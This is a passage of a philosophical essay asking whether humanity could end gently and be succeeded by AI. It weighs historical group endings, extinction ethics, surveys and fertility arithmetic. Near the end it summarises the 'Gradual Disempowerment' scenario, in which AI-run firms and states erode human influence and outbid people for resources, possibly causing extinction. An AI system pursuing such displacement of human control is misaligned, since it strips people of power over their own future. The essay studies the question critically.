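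Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to take the place of her sick daughter. Humanoid robots could similarly study particular people and learn to reproduce their voices, knowledge and affections. They could also receive people's memories as stories, images and sounds. There would not be enough robots to copy everybody, so somebody would have to decide who gets a successor, and which human traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world could agree on this by voting, and would hand the choice to a machine-learning algorithm.

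They expect these robots to lack human consciousness, and so to preserve only part of what is valuable in a human world. But they think that part is worth having. The robots could keep acquiring knowledge and treat one another well. They might even restart life from simple chemicals and steer its evolution towards beings like us.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because the new beings would be able to feel. The robots would then be less like heirs than like executors, looking after what humanity left until the new beings could inherit it. Good behaviour among the robots is harder to value. In the novel, Klara gives up part of her machinery in the hope of saving Josie, which matters because Josie can suffer. If one unconscious robot made the same sacrifice for another, it is not clear that anyone would benefit.

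Even if Lavazza and Vilaça are right about all of this, their case gives humanity no reason to *choose* a peaceful succession. Similarly, it is sensible for parents to name a guardian for their children, but finding a good one does not give them a reason to die.

### Comparing what the two kinds of heir receive

AI might remember better than human heirs do. Only a few people will ever read the Shaker records that Sister June Carpenter catalogued, but an AI could read every page and forget nothing. Still, the nieces who sat with Sister Frances Carr when she died remember her in a way that doesn't depend on records, and it is uncertain whether an AI would miss anyone.

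| | What passed to surrounding humanity | What could pass to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Kin** | Children, where members married out, as the Huguenots did. Celibate groups left nieces, nephews and more distant relatives. | No blood relatives. AIs would be descendants only in the cultural sense that Moravec and Quillette's essayist Hanson have in mind. |
| **Work** | Songs, furniture, farms and archives, which outsiders could use and enjoy much as the members had. | Almost anything on record, and whatever buildings and objects AIs maintained. Much of it would suit only human bodies. |
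| **Values** | Some survived and many did not, but the heirs already had human needs and emotions. | Priorities in a similar order to ours, on the evidence of Huang and colleagues. Training has to instil them, and Pachocki warns that further training can bend them. |
| **Remembrance** | Patchy, and dependent on relatives, scholars and a few enthusiasts. | Possibly far more complete, though perhaps without affection. |
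| **Experience** | Never in doubt. | In dispute. Successors without it would keep only part of what is valuable, according to Lavazza and Vilaça. |

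## What is lost only when the last human group ends

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second is worse than the first, and the third is worse still. Parfit asks which gap is greater. He expects most people to choose the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war, where nearly all the deaths occur. He himself thinks the gap between 99 and 100 per cent is very much greater.

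His reason is how much history may lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we squeeze a billion years into a day, five thousand years take up less than half a second. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild and still have nearly all of that time ahead of them.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the happiness that never came about. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world-wide community. They would regret that humanity had not yet achieved the best of these.

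Nobody is killed in a peaceful ending, so for our purposes the three outcomes should be:

1. All human groups continue.
2. All but one end peacefully.
3. All of them end peacefully.

Parfit happens to describe something close to the second outcome elsewhere in the book. A new disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists produce just enough of an antidote for the French. Every other nation dies out. The French live slightly less well than they would have, partly because they can no longer import new foreign art, literature or technology. (Parfit uses the case against the idea that a higher average quality of life always makes an outcome better. The French are the best-off nation in his story, so the average rises when the others disappear.)

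France has a little under 1 per cent of the world's people, so this is roughly the 99 per cent war without the killing. The world loses thousands of languages and almost every nation between outcomes 1 and 2, and one more nation between outcomes 2 and 3. By a simple count of endings the last step is trivial, but it removes any chance that people will spread across the empty continents and in time divide into new peoples with new languages, as the French still could in outcome 2.

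Parfit assumed that nothing of value would follow human extinction. But if AI systems carried on, there might still be a billion years of happiness, science and art. Whether losing the last humans is so much worse than losing most of them then depends on what would have made the human future valuable, and whether that requires humans.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked this group which difference was greater, the one between the first and second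 outcomes or the one between the second and third.

Some participants read one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. The third reminded participants that survivors could go on to have a long future, and the fourth described this future as better than today in every conceivable way.

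The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or some comparably permanent disaster) as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to extinction was the greater one.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
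|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras killed | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People made sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| People killed, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| People killed, with a wonderful future for survivors | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to neglect the long term unless prompted to consider it.

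The version about sterility is the closest to a peaceful ending. It doubled the figure in Britain, but the rise in the United States fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the two samples gives 39 per cent, against 22 per cent when the catastrophe kills people, so the effect is probably real. Most people still thought the first gap was greater. This may be because sterility seriously harms anyone who wanted children, and the first step sterilises 80 per cent of humanity. The experiment did not include a voluntary ending, which would not involve that harm.

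It did not include successors either. Participants who read about the wonderful future also read that extinction would mean "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which successionists deny. The high figures for this version suggest that many people care about how good the future would be. Successionists could appeal to that concern if they can persuade people that an AI future would be good.

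In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within about a century would be bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said it would, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

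The argument from precedent is appealing partly because few people regard the end of the Shakers as a catastrophe. Opinion polls can't settle a moral question, but anyone who counts that popular judgement as evidence should also count the judgement of most people that human extinction would be bad, even if it were painless.

### If only the manner of the ending matters

Torres sorts philosophical views about extinction by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the process is. Further-loss views hold that it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although nearly all of them reject killing as a means.

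If an equivalence view is correct, the disanalogy argument has little force against a truly gentle ending. The lack of surviving humans would matter only if it hurt people still alive, for example by leaving them without care in old age or causing the despair that Scheffler predicts. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and thinks extinction could cause suffering that other catastrophes do not.

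Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar position in 2017 through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On her view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, nobody would have done wrong.

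Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that this kind of contractualism can give weight to people who might exist, so Finneron-Burns needs a further argument for leaving them out. Their reply might help to show that a gentle extinction could be wrong. But a contractualist who gave weight to possible people might also have to give weight to possible AIs, which could object to humanity continuing to exist.

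James Lenman's claim that the timing of extinction does not matter from an impersonal point of view also favours an equivalence view. Jonathan Bennett is harder to classify. In a 1978 essay, which Knutzen discusses in *Unfinished Business* (2023), Bennett denies that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. Yet he also felt that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of humanity's long-term endeavours were incomplete. He regarded this "pro-humanity stand" as a personal preference and did not claim that others ought to share it.

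Equivalence views are less useful to successionists than they may appear. If, as Bennett thought, the happiness of possible beings is no reason to create them, then we have no reason to prefer a world full of happy AIs to an empty one. Peaceful succession would be permissible, but so would dying out without successors, and Shiller's case for making room for artificial minds would be much weaker. Successionists would also not need the precedents, since an equivalence view already implies that a harmless ending is acceptable for a group of any size.

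Pro-extinctionists have a different reason to doubt the precedents. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that people who worry about our effects on animals and the natural world are especially likely to doubt that extinction would be bad. The philosopher Paul Taylor suggested in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet it with a hearty "Good riddance!" When the Shaker villages emptied, other people went on farming and eating animals, so for someone with this view, the end of a group brings almost none of the benefits that the end of humanity would.

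### If happiness is what counts

Total utilitarians think we should maximize total happiness minus suffering. On this view, if the Parsis ended, the world would lose whatever happiness their descendants would have had. But other people might use the homes and resources the Parsis left to have more children, and those children's happiness could make up for the loss. No humans could make up for the loss after the last group ended, so total utilitarians should accept the disanalogy argument when it is about final extinction.

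Total utilitarians have much less reason to accept this argument when it is about AI succession, because in their view it doesn't matter who is happy. Sufficiently happy AIs could make up for the missing humans just as the Parsis' neighbours could make up for the missing Parsis. Humanity's ending would then be like the ending of any other group within a larger population, except that the rest of the population would be artificial.

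Succession would still be a gamble. The successionist from earlier was 56 per cent sure of leaving the world to beings who could enjoy it. Suppose that the alternative is a reliably happy human future, and that the AI future would contain no happiness or suffering in the other 44 per cent of cases. For the two futures to have equal expected happiness, the AI future would need to contain about 1.8 times as much happiness as the human one if its beings could enjoy it (1 divided by 0.56). Someone who expects vast numbers of efficient digital minds will think this easy to achieve. Even so, a total utilitarian might prefer to wait for better evidence, because humanity could still choose succession later but couldn't reverse it.

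### If humanity is valuable for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) defends a further-loss view that does not depend on adding up happiness. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for its usefulness to anyone. He thinks the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future.

This also gives Frick a reason to prefer a small population that lasts a long time to a large one that dies out quickly. Handfield saw no reason for that preference. Frick argues that we can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more instances of it, so we can have a reason to make humanity last without having a reason to make it more numerous.

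Many people seem to share Frick's preference. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare a humanity that lasts 300,000 years, with a million people alive at a time, to one that lasts 300 years, with a billion alive at a time. Participants preferred the longer history, although the total number of people and the amount of happiness were the same in both.

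Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that Frick has to be careful about what he is cherishing. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more Sphinxes, but humans die, so if we cherish only the humans we have, humanity will end. She compares humanity to a forest, which we can keep without planting another forest, but only if we replace its trees.

Frick's view supports the disanalogy argument, because the final value of humanity survives the end of any one group but not the end of the last. It also casts doubt on the precedents. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) reports that Frick compares humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. If cultures also have final value, something valuable in itself was lost when Manx stopped being anyone's mother tongue, even if nobody was wronged. The loss may not have been grave, but a successionist can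 no longer assume that nothing of value is lost in a peaceful ending.

It is less clear whether AI could take over humanity's final value. Frick says humanity is special because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought, moral sensitivity, art, music and science, and its sense of history. Machines might one day have all of these. But we don't usually treat things with final value as interchangeable. If a museum burned a Rembrandt to make room for a better painting, the Rembrandt's value would still be lost, even though the new painting would have value of its own.

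Fanciullo rejects Frick's view, along with every other view that recognizes some value beyond the welfare of future people. His argument concerns an extinction much like the one at issue here, in which no more people are born and the last generation lives out its life. He expects nearly everyone to prefer a future in which all lives are barely worth living to this extinction. Then he imagines changing those lives one at a time, so that each becomes barely *not* worth living.

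At some point, the bad in these lives slightly outweighs the good. Someone who thinks only welfare counts will then consider extinction the better outcome. Frick could say that humanity's final value outweighs this small net harm, but then humanity should continue even though its members' lives are, on balance, bad. Or he could say that the final value stops counting at exactly this point, which seems arbitrary.

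The first answer is not obviously absurd, because people accept some sacrifices to preserve other things they value for their own sake. A defender of Frick could say preserving humanity justifies a small deficit in welfare but not a large one. It is harder to explain how large a deficit is acceptable, and why people whose lives are not worth living should have to bear it.

### Unfinished work

Parfit's second group care most about the highest achievements in science, art and morality, and expect these to come in the future. Parfit was especially hopeful about non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. The end of a small group rarely damages these hopes much. If a Parsi mathematician leaves a problem unsolved, mathematicians elsewhere can continue with it. If humanity had ended, no human could continue with it, but an AI could.

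Knutzen turns Bennett's remark about the unfinished story into a theory of this kind. He contrasts it with Scheffler's concern for preserving what we already value, because he thinks it matters that culture develops. He also distinguishes reasons to keep the human story going from reasons to behave well if it continues. Making sure everyone has enough to eat may be more important than sending another probe into space, but it is not a reason for there to be more people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

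The example shows how easily a successionist could adopt this view. An AI could send the probe and learn the answer. Humans would not be there to hear it, and Knutzen's theory would have to explain why that matters. It may matter because the value lies in *our* finding out, just as someone who wants to climb a mountain is not satisfied when somebody else does.

Another proposed loss concerns the past. According to Fanciullo, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would wrong people who made great sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the generations exist and have lives worth living. When a group is absorbed into another, there are still people who benefit from its ancestors' sacrifices, though they may belong to the other group. AIs might benefit as well, though presumably few of the people who made these sacrifices had machines in mind. Knutzen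 is sceptical of such appeals to the past, and it does seem odd that a parent's sacrifice for a child should become worthless because humanity ends a thousand years later.

### Which successors count as humanity

So far, "humanity" has meant *Homo sapiens*, but some writers also count successors. *‘Humanity’* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, who wrote a 2020 book on existential risk, says his use of the word should cover any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. He values humans as the only beings we know of who can respond to moral reasons.

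On Bostrom's definition, a peaceful succession by intelligent AIs would not end humanity. On Ord's, the AIs would also have to be moral agents. If these conditions are met, the disanalogy argument does not apply, because humanity has not ended. Finneron-Burns draws the further consequence that if what matters is intelligence, science and art, and *Homo sapiens* will die out eventually anyway, perhaps we should hurry to build machines that can carry these on. She cites Shiller's thesis as a version of this conclusion.

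Nobody can show that humanity would survive by choosing a definition, of course. A person who dreads a world without people will dread it just as much after learning that Bostrom would still call it humanity. But Finneron-Burns gives some reasons to think that the biological definition isn't adequate either. She describes three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population.
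- A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government.

She expects many people to say that humanity is over in all three. Frick describes a similar case, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that any came before it. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

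Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, AI succession ends humanity even if the machines do everything humans can do. She considers such a succession no better than any other human extinction.

The hard part is explaining why the bodies matter, and for this she turns to the philosopher Bernard Williams. He distinguished objective value, which a thing would have from the point of view of the cosmos, from subjective value, which it has for us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may make no difference to the cosmos, but it can still matter to us because we feel a kinship with other humans.

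Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison with race is not quite fair, since racism is wrong largely because of what it does to its victims, and humans who go on having children do not wrong AIs that nobody has built. But the appeal to kinship has another weakness, because Shakers and Manx speakers felt kinship too. Anyone who relies on it must admit that the endings of their groups were also losses, at least to them. And if human bodies are valuable because they matter to us, it is not clear what would be lost if people stopped caring. A successionist could then remove the objection without answering it, by persuading everyone to welcome the machines.

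### Shiller's small human communities

Some of the losses described above are losses of variety. Shiller considers the objection that we should preserve humanity for the same reason that we preserve gorillas and blue whales, even if human lives are worse than artificial ones. He replies that humans differ from one another only within narrow limits, so the same resources could support a more varied population of artificial creatures. He also argues that humanity has greatly damaged natural diversity, and that a well-off artificial population could live on part of the Earth's resources and leave the rest to nature. Finally, he suggests that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more diverse.

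The second reply conflicts with a footnote in which Shiller mentions a stronger thesis, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth because wild animals suffer so much, and calls it about as plausible as his own. Anyone who accepted the stronger thesis would have no reason to return land to nature.

More importantly, the first reply doesn't answer the objection. People who want to save the gorilla want gorillas to exist, so replacing gorillas with a greater number of new species would not satisfy them.

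Shiller's allowance for small human communities does meet it. He thinks that if preserving a species has any value in itself, a token population would secure it. Frick might partly agree, since he doesn't think humanity's final value requires large numbers. But Frick also wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and Finneron-Burns would ask whether communities this small could sustain a culture that made progress. A few thousand people with good schools might manage it, but a few dozen probably would not.

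With this allowance, Shiller is defending a version of outcome 2, in which most human groups have ended but some small communities remain. The people in these communities could inherit from everyone else, and might one day repopulate the Earth if the AIs let them. The disanalogy argument does not apply to this future, because humanity would still exist. But a successionist can't use the attractions of this future to defend outcome 3, in which the last of these communities has ended too.

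Such communities would depend heavily on the surrounding AIs, much as Sabbathday Lake now depends on employees and volunteers. Shiller wants to keep human numbers small so that the remaining resources can go to artificial creatures, but he would not bar anyone from having natural children. If people in these communities chose to have large families, he would have to either let the population grow or restrict births.

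## Why some group endings were gentle, and whether a whole species could end that way

A few large families in Shiller's small human communities could upset his whole plan. The Shakers, however, could change their minds without affecting anyone else's plans, and other people's children did not interfere with the Shakers' plans. This was one of several circumstances that made their ending gentle, and a whole species could recreate only some of them.

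### Four conditions of a gentle ending

Besides the absence of killing, four things were true of the Shakers:

1. The members chose the way of life that led to the ending.
2. Anyone who regretted the choice could leave.
3. The choice did not bind people outside the group.
4. Later generations could revive what had ended.

The first and third limit the ending to people who chose it, and the other two allow mistakes to be corrected. A Shaker who missed family life could move to the next town and marry, and if people later regret the loss of the Shakers, a few enthusiasts could use the archives to start the group again.

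Other well-known cases meet the conditions less fully. The Huguenots in London chose to marry their neighbours, but they were in London because Louis XIV had outlawed their religion in France. Manx parents chose to speak English to their children, but people on the island said you would never earn a penny with Manx.

### Hebrew and Manx

Two languages have been revived, though revival sounds like the most far-fetched condition. Jews had largely stopped speaking Hebrew at home by about 200 CE, but they went on praying, studying and writing in it. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem, where he and his wife brought up their son to speak only Hebrew. Other families and schools followed, and several million people now speak Hebrew as their mother tongue.

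The gap was much shorter for Manx. Before Ned Maddrell died in 1974, enthusiasts had learned the language from him and other elderly speakers and recorded their voices. A Manx-language primary school opened in 2001. When UNESCO listed the language as extinct in 2009, its pupils wrote to ask what language they were writing in, and UNESCO changed the listing. More than two thousand islanders now know at least some Manx.

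Many speakers of endangered languages prefer to call a language without native speakers "sleeping". *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) also uses the term. It suits Hebrew and Manx, which were both revived. The revivals depended on written or recorded material, but they also depended on people who already spoke another language, wanted to speak Hebrew or Manx, and had children to teach it to.

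### Applying the conditions to everyone

A whole species could meet the condition of choice, at least in principle, because everyone might freely decide not to have children.

Someone who changed their mind about the end of humanity would find it much harder to leave, because there would be no other community to join. They would need a partner who had also changed their mind, and enough other couples to keep a population going. If everyone stopped having children today, people would have about five decades to reverse the decision before the youngest girls now alive reached the end of their fertile years. The last people might live for another fifty years after that, unable to have children unless somebody had kept frozen eggs and perfected an artificial womb.

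If everyone agreed to humanity's ending, there would be no outsiders for it to bind. But if even one couple disagreed, a complete ending would have to include two people who did not choose it.

If humanity ended, only AI could revive it. A successionist could plan for this by having AI systems store human DNA and bring people back if the succession went badly. That would be better than nothing, but it would depend on the AIs deciding that their own succession had gone badly. And unlike Ben-Yehuda's son, the first new humans would grow up without human parents.

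### How typical are gentle endings?

Nobody has a complete list of the human groups that have ended and how each one ended. The closest record is of languages. Bromham and colleagues studied 6,511 languages, more than 90 per cent of the world's spoken languages. They classified 37 per cent as threatened or worse, and about 13 per cent of those, roughly 310 languages, had no native speakers left.

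To find out what is associated with language endangerment, they tested 51 variables, including population, roads, schooling, climate, land use and the legal status of each language. They grouped variables that tend to rise and fall together, used part of the data to select good predictors, and tested them on the rest. They also corrected for the tendency of related or neighbouring languages to fare similarly.

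The strongest of the five main predictors was the number of native speakers, with smaller languages in more danger. Languages were also more endangered where there were more roads, where people spent more years at school, and where other languages nearby were endangered. Roads may matter because they connect remote places to towns, commerce and central government. But languages that bordered many others were less endangered, so contact with neighbours doesn't usually destroy a language, and people can speak several without giving up their own. Unless communities and governments intervene, Bromham and colleagues expect the rate of loss to triple within forty years, and more than 1,500 languages to disappear by the end of the century.

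Roads and schools are often gentle causes of language loss. A family may move to town for work and find that the children prefer the language of their classmates. But a figure for average years of schooling doesn't show how teachers treated children who spoke their home language. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that present-day data cannot capture past massacres, the punishment of speakers or the separation of children from their parents. Their best model explains 34 per cent of the variation in language endangerment. Coercion could account for much of the rest, but so could other influences they were unable to measure.

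In the United States, for example, Newland's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (2022) identified 408 federal boarding schools for Native children that operated between 1819 and 1969. The schools gave children English names, cut their hair, and discouraged or prevented them from using their own languages. Staff often enforced the rules by whipping children, putting them in solitary confinement or withholding food. A second volume two years later raised the count to 417 and confirmed that at least 973 children had died while attending the schools, according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024). Deb Haaland, then the Interior Secretary, said the government had set out to "steal" languages and cultures from these children.

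In a table of languages, a Native American language might look the same as Manx, because in both cases the grandparents spoke it and the grandchildren don't. The example also complicates the disanalogy argument, which treats surrounding humanity as a comfort to groups that are ending, because here the surrounding humanity ran the schools that suppressed the language. A successionist could correctly point out that a whole species has no larger human neighbour to bully it, but a humanity that was handing over to AI would have a powerful non-human neighbour.

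### The Parsis and Jiyo Parsi

The Parsis' decline is voluntary, in that no one forces them to have small families, but many of them are trying to stop it. They marry late or not at all, and DW reports 0.8 children per couple, with about 800 deaths a year against 300 births. A report presented at a conference of India's National Commission on Minorities in May 2026 warned that fewer than 10,000 might remain by 2101, according to the Free Press Journal's *The Parsi Community Is Facing Severe Existential Crisis*.

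In 2013 the Indian government launched a scheme called Jiyo Parsi ("long live the Parsis"), which pays for fertility treatment and offers counselling on marriage and family life. The community has also tried an official dating service. ThePrint quotes an early advertisement aimed at single Parsis: "After your parents, you'll inherit the family home. After you, the servants will." The joke is crude, but it expresses the same worry as the disanalogy argument about who will be left to inherit.

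The Ministry of Minority Affairs (2022) told parliament that the scheme had assisted 359 births by March 2022. Between 2020–21 and 2024–25 it assisted 232, or about 46 a year, in a community where deaths outnumber births by about 500 a year. The scheme continues, and in April 2026 the government opened a registration portal with the support of the Bombay Parsi Punchayet, a leading community body, according to the Free Press Journal's *Jiyo Parsi Scheme Gets Universal Registration Portal*.

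Parsis could also change who counts as a Parsi. Traditionally, the community does not accept the children of women who marry out. Shroff and Castro projected the population under different rules and found that accepting these children would make almost no difference at current fertility, because there are too few births overall. The Hindustan Times' *Can the great decline of the Parsis be stemmed?* (2026) calls extinction "perhaps now guaranteed", whether or not the community admits more people.

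This matters for the condition of choice. Each Parsi couple chose how many children to have, but hardly any chose the end of the Parsis, and many would pay to prevent it. Choosing a small family therefore does not mean consenting to the ending that many small families add up to. If humanity dwindled through low fertility, billions of people could likewise have had the number of children they wanted without choosing humanity's end.

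### Why quiet endings look more common than they are

Two biases make the precedents seem more reassuring than they should be.

Some group endings seem gentle partly because of how people pick their cases. Anyone who wants an example of a peaceful ending will leave aside massacre, epidemic and expulsion. Suppose a thousand groups have ended, 950 of them under duress. A writer could still choose from fifty quiet cases, and describing four of them would tell us nothing about the other 996. The starting point of the story also matters. The Huguenots look like a quiet case if we start in London in 1700 rather than in France in 1685.

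The other bias comes from who is judging. When we say that few people regard the end of Manx as a catastrophe, we are mostly reporting the opinion of people who grew up speaking English and lost nothing they can remember having. The people who minded most were probably the last native speakers, and they are dead. Carlsmith's point about the ancient Greeks applies here too, because almost anyone is content to be who they are. We can still ask the Parsis, though, and many of them say they are in a crisis.

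After a peaceful succession, AIs would write the verdict. They might well conclude that it had all gone smoothly.

### What one gentle case can prove

A successionist can reply that a single gentle ending proves that gentle endings are possible, however many groups met a worse fate. On this view, if the Shakers could end gently, other people can too, and the boarding schools don't matter because nobody is proposing to copy them.

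The reply is right that a gentle ending is possible, at least for groups whose members can leave and whose neighbours carry on. But anyone deciding whether to begin a succession needs to know how likely it is to stay gentle until it is complete, and estimating that requires looking at harsh endings as well as gentle ones.

The history of group endings counts modestly against peaceful succession. It gives a reason to distrust promises that an ending will be voluntary throughout, especially when a more powerful party stands to gain the land and resources. It doesn't show that a truly voluntary ending would be wrong. The evidence would be stronger if someone had counted the endings properly, and weaker if most of the harsh ones had causes, such as epidemics, that have little to do with succession.

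### The arithmetic of holdouts

Humanity can end peacefully only if almost everyone agrees to stop having children, because any holdouts would go on having them. No small group ever faced this difficulty. The Shakers, for example, could end even though almost nobody else joined them.

Suppose that 99.9 per cent of people stop having children. The remaining 0.1 per cent, or about 8.3 million people, carry on and grow by 1 per cent a year, which takes a little under three children per woman. After a century nearly everyone else has died, and there are about 22 million people in the world. To find out when the population is back where it started, we solve

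0.001 × 1.01^t = 1

which gives *t* = ln 1000 / ln 1.01, or about 694 years. That is a long time for a family but a short one for a species. Nor does it help much to persuade more people. Each time the number of holdouts falls by a factor of ten, the recovery takes only another 231 years, so long as enough of them remain to form a viable population.

A complete ending can therefore happen only if nearly everyone chooses not to have children, fertility stays low everywhere, or the people who would otherwise have children are put under some kind of pressure.

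### Near-unanimity

Most participants in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues thought human extinction would be bad. Some people might answer differently if asked about being succeeded by AI, but a successionist would need to persuade practically everyone, including people who see having children as a religious duty.

A majority vote would not solve the problem either. If 90 per cent of the world voted to end humanity, the other 10 per cent could still have children unless someone stopped them.

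A slow ending would also require each generation to agree to it. At one child per couple, the human population would take about eighteen generations to become too small to survive. Suppose each generation has a 90 per cent chance of sticking to the plan, whatever its parents did. The chance that all eighteen do so is 0.9^18, or about 15 per cent.

### Low fertility that lasts

Perhaps humanity could end without anyone agreeing to it, if people simply go on having few children. In *With a Whimper*, the population economists Geruso and Spears worry that humanity may become too small to protect itself or to achieve very much. They use the United Nations' central projection up to 2100 and then assume that every country converges on the same low fertility. If the long-run figure is 1.66 children per woman, as in the United States in 2020, fewer than 30 billion people will be born from now on.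 About 120 billion have been born already, which would be about four-fifths of everyone who will ever be born.

The exact figure makes less difference than one might expect:

| Children per woman in the long run | Where fertility is about this level | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 |
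| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2235 | 2270 |

For comparison, there were about 140 million births in 2022.

Geruso and Spears have good evidence that low fertility is hard to reverse. In 27 countries with reliable records, the average number of children women have over their lives has at some point fallen below 1.9, and it has not risen back above two in any of them. They also cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

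But this is still a long way from extinction, and Geruso and Spears don't expect the projection to hold until the last couple has one child. With modern lifespans, ten million births a year implies a population of at least 800 million. With 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 81 per cent of the size of the one before. Getting from a billion people down to 40,000, the higher estimate of a viable population, would take another 48 generations, or more than fourteen centuries. Fertility would have to stay low among every people on Earth for all that time. Reliable contraception is only a few generations old, so we have little idea how people will use it over such a long period.

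Geruso and Spears are not persuaded by the obvious objection that the Amish, or some other group with large families, will take over. The group's fertility would have to stay high and its children would have to stay in the group, and they doubt that either would happen. What counts as high fertility has fallen from about six children per woman to about 2.5, and may soon be 1.8. When they divided India's population into sixteen groups by education, region and religion, fertility was falling in every one. Children also often leave the way of life they grew up in. They cite a study by Vogl, which found that in populations with fewer than three children per woman, high-fertility families raise average fertility by only about 4 per cent. They also mention simulations by Warren, in which a small group with consistently high fertility took around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.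 The closeness to 694 years is mostly a coincidence, but it suggests the right order of magnitude.

This is a good answer to people who expect the Amish to rescue the world economy by 2300, but a less convincing reason to think that humanity would end. To survive, a group only needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay. If its women have six children each, it can lose almost two-thirds of them to the outside world and still maintain its numbers. If they have 2.5, it has to keep about 82 per cent. That is demanding, but only one group would have to manage it, and as everyone else dwindled there would be fewer outsiders for the children to join. Land would also be cheap. Geruso and Spears mention robotic wombs and synthetic nannies as things an optimist might hope for, and such a group could use those too.

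Low fertility by itself could thus make humanity very small, but it would probably leave somebody behind.

### Pressure

A government could try to complete the ending by forbidding the last holdouts to have children. That ending would not be peaceful in the sense successionists intend, and the ban might not work. Geruso and Spears write that governments that try to coerce people into having more or fewer children typically wreck lives, and that it is far from clear that such policies have changed fertility much.

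*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder kind of pressure, through which people could lose their influence over the world without anybody attacking them. It argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep the support of enough of them.

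AI could remove this need one step at a time:

- A firm lets AI make more of its decisions because its competitors do, and firms that insist on human oversight fall behind.
- As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and the economy produces more of what AI-run businesses want and less of what people want.
- The state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can afford to listen less.
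- People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what to propose, how to write it and what the existing law means.

People might try to use one system to correct another, for instance by having the state support everyone who has lost a job. But this makes those people dependent on the state just when it needs them less. In the milder version of the scenario, humans stay rich and comfortable while their share of power shrinks. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction.

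Births might fall along the way even if nobody were forbidden to have children. A couple who can't afford a home may decide against children, and someone with a devoted artificial companion may never look for a partner. From outside, the result could look just like the voluntary ending Shiller has in mind.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture might end up in a position next to AI like that of many Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures are flourishing, with new art, digital media and closer ties between peoples, but they have little influence in the states that surround them. The comparison fits the outcome, but these peoples did not lose their influence gently. They lost their land, and the government sent their children to boarding schools.

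### Whether drifting into it counts as consent

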